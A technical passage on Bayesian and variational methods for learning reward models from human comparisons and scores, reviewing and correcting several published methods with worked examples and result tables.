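At $\lambda=1000$ the rater's parameters are off by about 0.001 each, so a learner with the wrong $\lambda$ in this test can only trust an excellent rater too little, which wastes some good labels. Trusting a poor rater too much is more dangerous because the rater's bad labels would mislead the learner, and the test can't measure how much damage this does.

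The trajectory version is robust to the choice of $\lambda$ because, with a standard normal prior, $\lambda$ affects the fitted $\vartheta$ only through the prior variance $1+1/\lambda^2$. This variance is 1.01 at $\lambda=10$ and practically 1 at $\lambda=1000$, so the two values give almost the same estimate and the same ranking of trajectories. However, with unlimited comparisons, the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ is about a hundred times larger at $\lambda=10$ than at $\lambda=1000$. When scores are also available, as in the table above, changing $\lambda$ can change the estimate itself considerably.

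### A prior centred on an existing reward function

Developers often have a rough reward function before they collect any comparisons. If it is linear in the features, using it as a prior just means setting $\mu_0$ to its parameters, and $\theta-\mu_0$ is then the correction that the data require. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, apply the same idea to neural networks that learn rewards for robots. They write the reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

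$$r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big),$$

where $r^0$ is the existing reward function and a network learns the residual $r'$ from comparisons.

They derive their loss as a MAP estimate. If the true reward is normal with mean $r^0$ and variance $s^2$, its negative log-density is $(r-r^0)^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant. Since $r-r^0=r'$, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus $r'^2/(2s^2)$. This is the Gaussian prior again, but applied to reward values instead of parameters.

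The objective in their main text omits the factor $1/(2s^2)$. Their Bradley-Terry loss is an average over the comparisons, whereas the likelihood requires a sum, so with $N$ comparisons, a penalty weight of 1 on the average corresponds to $s^2=1/(2N)$. For 5,000 comparisons, that is a standard deviation of 0.01. The developer would be assuming that the existing reward is almost exactly right, and this assumption would become stronger with every new comparison.

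In practice, Cao and colleagues drop the penalty and put a tanh function at the end of the residual network, which keeps $r'$ between −1 and 1. A squared penalty penalizes every correction, and large ones much more, whereas tanh allows any correction within this range without penalty and makes larger ones impossible. This amounts to a uniform prior on that range.

The tanh does keep rewards finite when the data are one-sided, but the bound is loose. It applies to each time step, so with 50-step clips, for example, the residual could change the reward gap between two clips by up to 100. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 10 already makes the choice practically certain.

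#### What the robot experiments found

Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prior reward:

- a hand-written one, mostly based on the distances between the robot's hand, an object and a goal;
- one that GPT-5 wrote as code after reading the simulator's source file;
- one inferred from 50 or 100 demonstrations.

The baseline was PEBBLE, which learns a reward model and a robot's behaviour together from comparisons. On eight simulated tasks, a program supplied the comparisons according to the true reward. All three priors generally led to faster learning than PEBBLE.

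They also tested unreliable comparisons on a button-pressing task. In one condition the program chose partly at random, and in two others it made mistakes in 10% or 15% of its choices. For the conditions with mistakes, they used another baseline, MRN. Final success rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Partly random choices | 10% mistakes | 15% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without prior reward | 71.8 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
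| Hand-written prior | 98.5 | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 prior | 94.9 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Prior from demonstrations | 86.6 | 46.5 | 28.8 |

A good prior therefore compensates for a fair number of wrong labels. But these errors were random, so the experiment provides little evidence about a rater with a consistent bias.

Results also depend on how a developer uses the existing reward. On the same task, training a reward network on demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons reached only 20% success, while keeping the demonstration reward fixed and learning a residual reached 100%. Fine-tuning uses the demonstration reward only as a starting point, and nothing in the later loss keeps the network near it.

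One result is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian interpretation. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, the robot still reached 100% success. A Gaussian prior centred on a reversed reward should pull the estimate in the wrong direction and make learning harder. But the residual network receives $r^0$ as an input, so it can learn that low values are good and compensate. The tanh bound allows a large enough correction if the prior reward varies by less than 2.

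Part of the benefit may therefore come from $r^0$ as an informative input rather than from the assumption that the true reward is close to it. Giving PEBBLE's network $r^0$ as an extra input, without adding it to the reward, would separate the two explanations. The ablations in the main text don't include this comparison, but they do show that the prior reward is not sufficient alone, since robots trained only on it reached at most 60% success.

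The evidence from human raters is more limited. Five volunteers gave 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, and the method with a prior learned faster than PEBBLE. But the interface displayed each clip's total reward above the animation as a reference, so the volunteers' choices were not independent of it.

The policies tested on a physical robot arm were trained in simulation, again with comparisons from a program. The prior rewarded only bringing the hand close to the object. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a block and moved it to a target in 95% of attempts, compared with none for PEBBLE. On an easier pushing task the difference was small, with 95% success using the prior and 90% for PEBBLE. The prior seems to help most when the robot would otherwise rarely do anything worth comparing.

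### A prior on reward gaps in direct policy training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began, and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on these rewards. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, add prior knowledge in the form of a reward gap $\Delta_r$ between 0 and 1, which they take from an existing reward model. The loss for a pair becomes

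$$-\ln\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-\Delta_r\,r_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

At $\Delta_r=1$ this is ordinary DPO. When the existing model rates both responses almost equally, $\Delta_r$ is close to zero and training hardly lowers the probability of the rejected one, which is useful when both responses are good. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, from 45.5% to 59.2%.

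Lan and colleagues present the method as MAP estimation, but their prior is not a probability distribution over rewards. They define it as

$$\frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}+e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}+e^{\Delta_r r_{\text{rejected}}}},$$

and state that it always lies between 0 and 1. With rewards of 0 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, and $\Delta_r=0.5$, it equals 1.40. The formula also depends on which response won, so it cannot describe a belief held before the comparison. It is more accurate to see $\Delta_r$ as a weight on the rejected response. Existing reward models also supplied the preferences in these experiments, so the weight restores some of the information about the size of the gap that a bare choice leaves out.

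## Turning the minimum into posterior samples

Minimising the combined loss gives a single estimate of the reward parameters, with no measure of how wrong it might be. A learner needs that measure to choose which outputs to try next. Suppose output A has an estimated reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and output B has 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two errors are independent, B is better than A with probability 0.42. A learner that uses only the estimates picks A in every round. It gets scores only for the outputs it picks, so it may never correct its estimate of B, even if B is better.

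In the bandit paper, Agnihotri and colleagues use posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. In each round, the learner draws one value of $\theta$ from the posterior and picks the output that would be best if that value were correct. In the example, the learner would pick B in 42% of rounds at first. If B then scored poorly, the posterior for B would narrow around a low value and the learner would stop picking it.

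The trajectory version also needs samples to produce two different policies in each episode. The learner draws two samples, computes the best policy for each, and asks the rater to compare the resulting trajectories. If it used the minimum both times, the policies would be identical and their trajectories would differ only by chance.

### How the noise enters the loss

Drawing from the exact posterior is impractical, so Agnihotri and colleagues add random noise to the loss, minimise it, and treat the minimum as a sample. With two corrections to the printed formulas, which are explained below, one sample takes four steps:

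- Add noise $\zeta_s$ to every score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the noise that the model already assumes in the scores.
- Give every comparison a random weight $\omega_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The bandit paper uses $p=0.5$, so a coin flip decides whether a comparison stays in the loss.
- Draw a random shift for each prior term, $\theta'\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_0)$ and $\vartheta'\sim\mathcal N(0,I/\lambda^2)$.
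- Minimise the perturbed loss

$$\tfrac12\sum_s(R_s+\zeta_s-A_s^\top\theta)^2+\sum_n\omega_n\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta x_n^\top\vartheta}\big)+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\theta-\vartheta+\vartheta'\rVert^2+\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0-\theta')^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0-\theta').$$

The weights are never negative, so the loss is still convex and has exactly one minimum, even if every weight is zero. Drawing another sample requires new noise and another minimisation.

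The method is based on the bootstrap, in which statisticians refit a model to many resampled copies of the data and use the spread of the results to measure error. Christiano and colleagues' group of reward networks was a bootstrap of this kind. The Bayesian bootstrap replaces resampling with random weights. In ensemble sampling, which Lu and Van Roy proposed in 2017, the learner maintains a fixed set of models, each fitted to differently perturbed data, and picks one at random in each round. Agnihotri and colleagues instead solve the whole problem again in every round. This takes little compute with the eight unknowns in their bandit experiments, but a large network would need a full training run for every sample.

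### Why quadratic terms give exact samples

Take a single reward parameter with a standard normal prior, no comparisons, and $m$ scores for an output with feature value 1. The posterior is normal with mean $\sum_sR_s/(m+1)$ and variance $1/(m+1)$. The minimum of the perturbed loss is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_s(R_s+\zeta_s)+\theta'}{m+1}.$$

The numerator contains $m+1$ independent noise terms of variance 1, so the variance of $\hat\theta$ is $(m+1)/(m+1)^2=1/(m+1)$. Since $\hat\theta$ is normal and its mean and variance match the posterior's, it is an exact posterior sample.

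The same holds for any number of parameters. Stack $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ into one vector $z$, and divide each score and each prior condition by its standard deviation. A quadratic loss then has the form $\tfrac12\lVert y-Mz\rVert^2$, and the perturbation adds a standard normal vector $\varepsilon$ to $y$. The minimum is $(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top(y+\varepsilon)$, with covariance

$$(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top M\,(M^\top M)^{-1}=(M^\top M)^{-1},$$

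which is the posterior covariance. The reward-fit, coupling and prior terms would therefore give exact samples on their own. The added noise has to match the assumed noise, so if scores have variance $v$, $\zeta_s$ needs variance $v$ too, alongside the reweighted squared errors described earlier.

The random shifts in the priors matter most when data are scarce. Without $\theta'$, the variance of the samples in the one-parameter example would be $m/(m+1)^2$. Before the first score, this is zero although the posterior variance is 1, so every sample would be the same and the learner would not explore.

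With comparisons, this method no longer gives exact posterior samples. One cannot add normal noise to a choice as one can to a number, and random weights are only a substitute. The minimum is also no longer a linear function of the noise, and the target posterior is not normal.

### Two errors in the printed formulas

The sign error mentioned earlier is in the bandit paper's perturbed preference term,

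$$-\sum_n\omega_n\Big[\beta c_n^\top\vartheta+\ln\!\big(e^{\beta c_n^\top\vartheta}+e^{\beta r_n^\top\vartheta}\big)\Big],$$

where $c_n$ and $r_n$ are the features of the chosen and rejected outputs. The sign before the logarithm should be a minus, as it is in Agnihotri and colleagues' 2026 paper. To see the effect, take $\beta=1$, one feature, a chosen output with feature value 1 and a rejected one with value 2. The rater preferred less of the feature, so $\vartheta$ should fall. At $\vartheta=0$ the correct loss has a slope of 0.5, which lowers $\vartheta$. The printed loss has a slope of −2.5, which raises it, five times as strongly. The printed term also curves downward, so the paper's claim that the perturbed loss is convex would be false. Since comparisons improved the learner's performance in the experiments, the code probably had the right sign.

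The second error, which both papers make, is in the prior draws. With no data, the perturbed loss is lowest at $\theta=\mu_0+\theta'$ and $\vartheta=\theta+\vartheta'$. This is an exact draw from the prior if both shifts have mean zero. But the papers give both shifts a mean of $\mu_0$, although the loss already subtracts $\mu_0$. The samples of $\theta$ then centre on $2\mu_0$ and those of $\vartheta$ on $3\mu_0$, which are 4 and 6 for a weight with a prior mean of 2.

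The formulas are correct only if $\mu_0=0$, as in the 2026 paper's image-generation experiment. A developer who sets $\mu_0$ to an existing reward function has to correct them. Without the correction, the error shrinks gradually as the number of scores grows. In the one-parameter example, the average sample is too high by $\mu_0/(m+1)$ after $m$ scores.

### How wide the random weights make the samples

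Random weights produce roughly the right spread only for some values of $p$. To see why, consider one rater parameter and enough comparisons that the priors hardly matter. Let $g_n$ and $h_n$ be the slope and curvature of the $n$th comparison's loss at the unperturbed minimum, and let $H=\sum_nh_n$. The slopes add up to zero there, and the posterior variance is about $1/H$. Random weights move the minimum by approximately

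$$\delta\approx-\frac{\sum_n(\omega_n-p)\,g_n}{pH}.$$

Each weight has variance $p(1-p)$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\delta)\approx\frac{p(1-p)\sum_ng_n^2}{p^2H^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\sum_ng_n^2}{H^2}.$$

Suppose the rater follows the model and picks the first of two outputs with probability $q$, and the outputs differ by $x$. The squared slope is $\beta^2x^2(1-q)^2$ if the rater picks the first output and $\beta^2x^2q^2$ if they pick the second. Its average is $\beta^2x^2q(1-q)$, which equals the curvature. With many such comparisons, $\sum_ng_n^2$ is therefore close to $H$, and the variance of the samples is about $(1-p)/p$ times the posterior variance.

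Suppose $\beta=1$ and a rater picks the output with one more unit of a feature in 80 of 100 pairs. Then $H=100\times0.8\times0.2=16$, and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.25. The last column below shows how often an interval containing 95% of the samples would contain the true value.

| $p$ | Where the papers use it | Variance relative to posterior | Standard deviation in the example | Actual coverage |
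|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Bandit paper | 1 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 2026 paper, offline comparisons | 2/3 | 0.20 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 2026 paper, online comparisons | 1/3 | 0.14 | 74% |

When the prior matters, the weights, which average $p$, also shrink the preference term to a fraction $p$ of its proper size, while the prior terms stay at full strength. If the comparisons and the prior carry equal information about a parameter, the posterior centres halfway between the prior mean and the value that the comparisons alone suggest. With $p=0.5$, the samples centre only a third of the way from the prior mean to that value.

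Doubling the weights, so that they are 0 or 2 with equal probability, corrects this. Their average is then 1 and their variance is also 1, which keeps the spread right. The earlier example of four wins out of four, with a standard normal prior on the reward gap, shows how much difference it makes:

| Distribution of the reward gap | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.10 | 0.77 |
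| Perturbed minimum, weights 0 or 1 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Perturbed minimum, weights 0 or 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The published weights give about the right spread, but they put the centre 40% too low. Doubling the weights removes most of that error. A small error remains because the slopes are unusually small when every choice goes the expected way, so dropping comparisons creates too little noise.

### Weights chosen for performance

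According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, its weight probabilities are the ones that maximise performance. Because they were tuned this way, good results with them do not show that the samples have the same spread as the posterior. By the calculation above, the samples' spread is too narrow. The probabilities also give an online comparison 25% more weight on average than an offline one ($0.75/0.6$), although the model treats both as choices by the same rater.

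The algorithm's final step may be part of the reason. The idealised version returns the policy for the MAP estimate, but the practical version computes its final policy from one more perturbed minimum. Noise in the samples therefore directly worsens that policy, so tuning for performance will favour less noise. Agnihotri and colleagues could avoid this by minimising the unperturbed loss once at the end, which would let them choose the weights for exploration alone.

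Too little spread in the posterior samples may be harmless in a short experiment, where exploration takes time. It matters more if a developer wants to use the samples to estimate probabilities, such as the risk that a feature lowers the true reward.

The trajectory loss has a separate problem with the transition probabilities. The random weight of an online comparison also multiplies the transitions in both of its trajectories, while the Dirichlet prior stays unperturbed. Suppose an action can lead to two states and the learner has tried it once. With a flat prior, every sample that keeps this episode assigns probability 1 to the observed state, whereas the exact posterior gives that state an average probability of 2/3. The learner could draw from the exact posterior instead, since it is a known Dirichlet distribution.

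The image-generation experiment hardly tests the perturbed loss. Agnihotri and colleagues train a policy network that outputs a predicted noise vector and a scale for random variation around it, which they call analogous to minimising the perturbed loss. But random variation in a policy's actions is different from uncertainty about the reward parameters, and one can increase without the other.

Agnihotri and colleagues say the approximation is challenging to analyse theoretically for the bandit version, and they rely on experiments instead. Their regret bounds cover only the idealised algorithm, which uses exact posterior samples.

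### Using the curvature at the minimum

The Laplace approximation needs only one minimisation. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the minimum. The distribution's inverse covariance is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that point. This works because a smooth loss is close to quadratic near its minimum, and the negative logarithm of a normal density is quadratic.

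For the combined loss with unit score noise, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sum_sA_sA_s^\top+\lambda^2I+\Sigma_0^{-1}&-\lambda^2I\\[2pt]-\lambda^2I&\beta^2\sum_np_n(1-p_n)x_nx_n^\top+\lambda^2I\end{pmatrix},$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability of the $n$th choice. With four features it has eight rows and eight columns. After inverting it once, a computer can draw thousands of samples almost for free. In the example of four wins, the approximation has mean 1.04 and standard deviation 0.75, which is closer to the exact posterior than either set of random weights. It is symmetric, so it misses the posterior's longer tail towards large gaps. For the small linear problems in the bandit paper, it would still be a natural alternative to the perturbed loss, and Agnihotri and colleagues do not compare the two.

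Stanford's slides use the same method for a Gaussian process, a model in which the reward can be any smooth function and the prior correlates the rewards of similar outputs through a covariance matrix $K$. They give the posterior covariance as $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p(1-p)$.

But a diagonal $W$ is wrong for the rewards of individual outputs, because a comparison depends only on their difference. For one comparison of two outputs, the correct matrix is

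$$W=p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the two rewards have independent standard normal priors and $p=0.5$. The correct version leaves the variance of their sum at its prior value of 2, because a comparison gives no information about the overall level of reward. The diagonal version wrongly reduces it to 1.6.

The Laplace approximation is hard to apply to neural networks because its matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 5,000 parameters needs 25 million entries, and one with a billion parameters needs $10^{18}$. One solution is to apply the approximation only to the weights that change during fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original network and trains small added matrices. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites 2024 work by Yang and colleagues that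 combined LoRA with the Laplace approximation for language-model reward models. This approach treats the frozen weights as known exactly, so the samples don't reflect any uncertainty about them.

### Filtering in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik also keep a normal distribution over part of a network's parameters, but they update it after every comparison instead of fitting the network again. They first train a small reward network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps and save 200 snapshots of its weights. From these they extract the 200 directions in which the weights varied most. The network's weights are then

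$$w=w_*+Bz,$$

where $w_*$ is the last snapshot, the columns of $B$ are the 200 directions, and $z$ is a vector of 200 unknown coordinates. The covariance of $z$ has only 40,000 entries, however large the network is.

The updates come from the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an unknown state from noisy measurements. For each comparison, the filter computes the Bradley-Terry probability at the current mean of $z$ and approximates it by a straight line around that point. It then treats the rater's choice as this probability plus normal noise. These assumptions give the update a closed form, so the filter can process each comparison once and discard it.

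The filter uses a fixed noise variance of 0.07, but the variance of a real choice is $p(1-p)$, which depends on the pair. The filter also treats the probabilities of the two possible choices as separate measurements with independent noise, although either one determines the other. For $\beta=1$, a comparison should add $p(1-p)$ to the inverse variance of the reward gap, but the filter adds $2p^2(1-p)^2/0.07$. For a tied pair, that is 1.79 instead of 0.25, about seven times too much. For a pair with $p=0.99$, it is only about a quarter of the correct amount. The filter's distribution is therefore not the Bradley-Terry posterior, even for a linear reward.

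Zhou and Biyik interpret the 0.07 as roughly the probability of a wrong label. But a variance of 0.07 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.26, which would change a probability much more. They found the method sensitive to all three of its noise settings and tuned them, so how spread out its samples are depends on tuning too.

#### Choosing comparisons with the samples

They want to ask the rater about the most informative pairs. For each candidate pair, they draw 100 networks and compute the average choice probability. The pair's score is the entropy of this average minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half the networks predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the score is $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. If all the networks predict 0.5, the average is the same but the score is zero, because the rater's answer would not help distinguish between the networks.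 A single minimum would give every pair a score of zero, since there is only one prediction to average.

The experiments covered 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. A program supplied the choices and made mistakes in roughly 5–15% of them. Each method received 60 comparisons after the first eight, and Zhou and Biyik measured how well it predicted 3,000 held-out ones, using the log-probability of the correct answers. They summarised learning by the normalised area under this curve:

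| Alternative method | Filter's advantage | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.05 | <0.001 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network) | 0.25 | <0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.21 | <0.001 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.01 | 0.064 |

The filter was also much faster. It took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling, and was about five times as fast as the five networks. Much of this gap arises because the other methods retrained on all earlier data after every comparison. When Zhou and Biyik limited them to the same amount of computation as the filter, the methods based on gradient descent failed to learn, while last-layer sampling still worked. The Laplace approximation's poor performance may also be partly due to its prior, which had a precision of 1,000, or a standard deviation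 of about 0.03 per weight.

Choosing comparisons by their information score had an advantage over random pairs of only 0.01 for the filter (p = 0.077), compared with a highly significant 0.12 for the five separate networks. The filter's main strength is therefore learning well from few comparisons. These experiments give little evidence that its samples show where the reward is still uncertain.

Zhou and Biyik also tested calibration, meaning whether choices predicted with 80% probability occur 80% of the time. On one walking task with three runs per method, the filter had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. This result is only indirect evidence about the samples, because a single well-fitted model can also predict choices with the right probabilities.

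With real labels from crowd workers, no method predicted choices well, and none did better by selecting its own comparisons. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a normal distribution cannot represent because it has only one peak. The single peak can't be the whole explanation, since the separately trained networks don't have that limit and also did poorly. A single reward function could at best describe the workers' average taste.

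The largest networks in the scaling tests had about two million parameters, and Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the approach works for reward models the size of current language models. Using a subspace of 200 directions also means treating everything outside it as known, which is a stronger assumption for larger networks.

The filter has no separate rater parameters, but one could add them by tracking $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ together and including the coupling term in the starting distribution. In the linear model, the updates for scores would then be exact, and only the comparisons would need the straight-line approximation.

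## Averaging over latent variables instead of maximising over them

Minimising the combined loss gives a single value of the rater parameters $\vartheta$, the one that is most probable together with $\theta$. The alternative is to average over all possible values of $\vartheta$ before choosing $\theta$. The first method maximises $p(\theta,\vartheta\mid D)$ over both $\theta$ and $\vartheta$, while the second maximises $\int p(\theta,\vartheta\mid D)\,d\vartheta$ over $\theta$ alone.

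Averaging over $\vartheta$ instead of maximising over it often makes no difference. If every term of the loss is quadratic, the posterior is normal and both approaches give the same $\theta$. If a single rater labels many pairs, the labels determine $\vartheta$ almost exactly, so there is little to average over. The two estimates differ when there are many raters, each with their own $\vartheta$ and only a few labels.

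### Many raters with one label each

Suppose two outputs differ by one unit of a single feature, so $\theta$ is the reward gap between them. Let $\lambda=\beta=1$, with a flat prior on $\theta$. Each rater has a personal $\vartheta_i\sim\mathcal N(\theta,1)$ and sees the pair once. Suppose 75% of raters choose the first output.

Joint maximisation finds the best $\vartheta_i$ for every rater. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

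$$\vartheta=\theta+1-\sigma(\vartheta)\ \text{ for raters who chose the first output},\qquad \vartheta=\theta-\sigma(\vartheta)\ \text{ for the others},$$

and $\theta$ must equal the mean of all the $\vartheta_i$. The solution is $\theta=1.13$, with $\vartheta=1.34$ for the majority and $0.51$ for the minority.

Averaging asks which $\theta$ makes a randomly drawn rater choose the first output 75% of the time:

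$$\int\sigma(\vartheta)\,\mathcal N(\vartheta;\theta,1)\,d\vartheta=0.75 .$$

The estimate is $\theta=1.31$, which is the true gap, up to sampling error, if the model is right. A true gap of 1.13 would produce a 72–28 split instead. Adding more raters doesn't help joint maximisation, because each rater adds a new unknown and only one label.

The size of the difference depends on how much raters vary:

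| $\lambda$ | Plain Bradley-Terry | Joint maximisation | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.78 |

Joint maximisation, unlike plain Bradley-Terry training, is supposed to correct for the raters' errors, but at $\lambda=1$ it makes only about a seventh of the correction.

The minority's estimate of 0.51 helps explain this. Because it is positive, the fitted model treats everyone in the minority as rating the first output higher but choosing carelessly. Under averaging, about 23% of them rate the second output higher. Joint maximisation leaves these people out, even though there are many of them, because their opinions are less probable than the single best explanation.

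For other values of $\beta$, the result depends on $\beta/\lambda$, and the gap is in units of $1/\beta$. Agnihotri and colleagues' bandit defaults give $\beta/\lambda=0.1$, where the two approaches practically agree. If $\lambda$ were 10 and $\beta$ stayed at their default of 10, the middle row of the table would apply. The bias would then matter for their extension to several raters, especially if scores are also available to fix the unit of reward.

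Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this kind of bias in 1948. In their best-known example, someone measures many objects twice each, with the same unknown noise variance every time. Maximum likelihood estimates each object's size as the midpoint of its two measurements. The midpoint is usually closer to the measurements than the true size is, so the estimated noise variance converges to half the true value as the number of objects grows. Raters in the example above have a prior that ties them to $\theta$, which weakens the bias but doesn't remove it.

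### Averaging in closed form

If raters always choose the output they rate higher, averaging over normally distributed rater errors gives a simple formula, the Thurstone probability discussed earlier. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) built a reward model on this idea in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

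They first prove that, with hidden context and enough comparisons of random pairs, plain Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another output. This can differ from ranking by average benefit. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Suppose information about a grant for poor students has a benefit of −1 for 80% of users and +10 for the other 20%. The average benefit is +1.2, but four in five comparisons favour leaving the information out.

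Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, because a choice does not record how much the rater cares. Squared-error regression on scores does recover it, which is another reason to keep the reward-fit term where scores exist.

Their reward model gives each output a distribution of scores instead of one number. In the first version the distribution is normal, with a mean $m$ and a variance $v$ that a network computes from the output. The loss for a comparison is

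$$-\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{chosen}}-m_{\text{rejected}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{chosen}}+v_{\text{rejected}}}}\right).$$

The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores and splits ties equally between the two outputs. The later ordinal model fails to split ties equally. Both versions draw the two outputs' scores independently, which is unrealistic when one person rates both, because that person's tastes affect both scores.

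The experiments used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, and how accurate each model was on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

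| Reward model, trained on both halves | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, pessimistic score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the first percentile of the distribution, so it is low for answers that are good by one criterion and terrible by the other. The improvement comes entirely from using this score, since with mean scores both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than Bradley-Terry.

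The distributions also helped to detect the hidden criterion. In the version that uses normal distributions, the response explained 89% of the variance in scores when training used only helpfulness data and 77% when it used only harmlessness data, but only 53% when it used both. Developers can therefore use this method to detect that raters are applying different standards, but not to learn what a particular rater wants, because it averages over raters without inferring anything about each one.

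### Deriving the ELBO

With a finite $\beta$, the average of a logistic function over a normal distribution has no closed form, and a rater with several comparisons requires the average of a product of such functions. Variational methods replace the average with a lower bound that is easier to compute. Let $D_i$ be one rater's comparisons and let $q(\vartheta)$ be any distribution we can sample from. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

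$$\ln p(D_i\mid\theta)=\ln\int p(D_i\mid\vartheta)\,p(\vartheta\mid\theta)\,d\vartheta=\ln\,\mathbb E_q\!\left[\frac{p(D_i\mid\vartheta)\,p(\vartheta\mid\theta)}{q(\vartheta)}\right].$$

The logarithm curves downward, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Therefore

$$\ln p(D_i\mid\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(D_i\mid\vartheta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\vartheta\mid\theta)\big).$$

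The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Its first term is the expected log-likelihood of the choices, and the other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\mathbb E_q[\ln(q/p)]$, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$ and is zero only if they are equal. The bound falls short of the true value by $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\vartheta\mid D_i,\theta))$, so it is exact when $q$ is the posterior of $\vartheta$.

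For a comparison with the combined loss, let $q$ be normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Flipping the sign of the ELBO turns it into a loss:

$$\sum_n\mathbb E_q\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta x_n^\top\vartheta}\big)+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\theta-m\rVert^2+\frac d2\big(\lambda^2s^2-1-\ln\lambda^2s^2\big).$$

| Combined loss | Variational loss |
|---|---|
| Preference likelihood at one $\vartheta$ | The same term, averaged over $q$ |
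| Coupling between $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ | Coupling between $\theta$ and the mean of $q$ |
| No counterpart | Penalty for a width $s$ other than $1/\lambda$ |
| Reward fit and prior on $\theta$ | Unchanged, if $\theta$ remains a single estimate |

If we fix $s$ at almost zero, the width penalty is constant, $\vartheta$ always equals $m$, and we get the combined loss back. Joint maximisation is thus the special case in which $q$ is constrained to have no spread.

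Letting $s$ vary removes almost all of the bias in the example. The estimate of $\theta$ is 1.31. The best $q$ is centred at 1.53 for the majority and 0.67 for the minority, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 for both. For known $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the loss is still convex in $\theta$, $m$ and $s$.

Averaging also prevents the runaway growth in $\lambda$ described earlier. At the minimum of the loss, $1/\lambda^2$ equals the average of $\lVert\theta-m\rVert^2/d+s^2$ over raters. The $s^2$ term, which joint maximisation leaves out, keeps the loss bounded below, although estimating $\lambda$ well still takes several labels per rater.

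### A latent variable for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used the ELBO to infer what individual users want. The reward $r(\text{output},z)$ depends on a latent vector $z$ for each user. An encoder network takes a few of the user's labelled pairs and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q(z)$. For a new user, the developer runs the encoder once and doesn't have to fit anything.

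In the language-model experiments, the simulated users disagreed by design. In the Pets data, two users agree on the best and worst animal but rank the middle two in opposite orders. Other users came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings on several attributes, and each chose responses by one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Users and base model | Bradley-Terry | Normal score distribution or fixed scores | Latent user vector |
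|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disagreements only (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Two attributes (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Four attributes (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |
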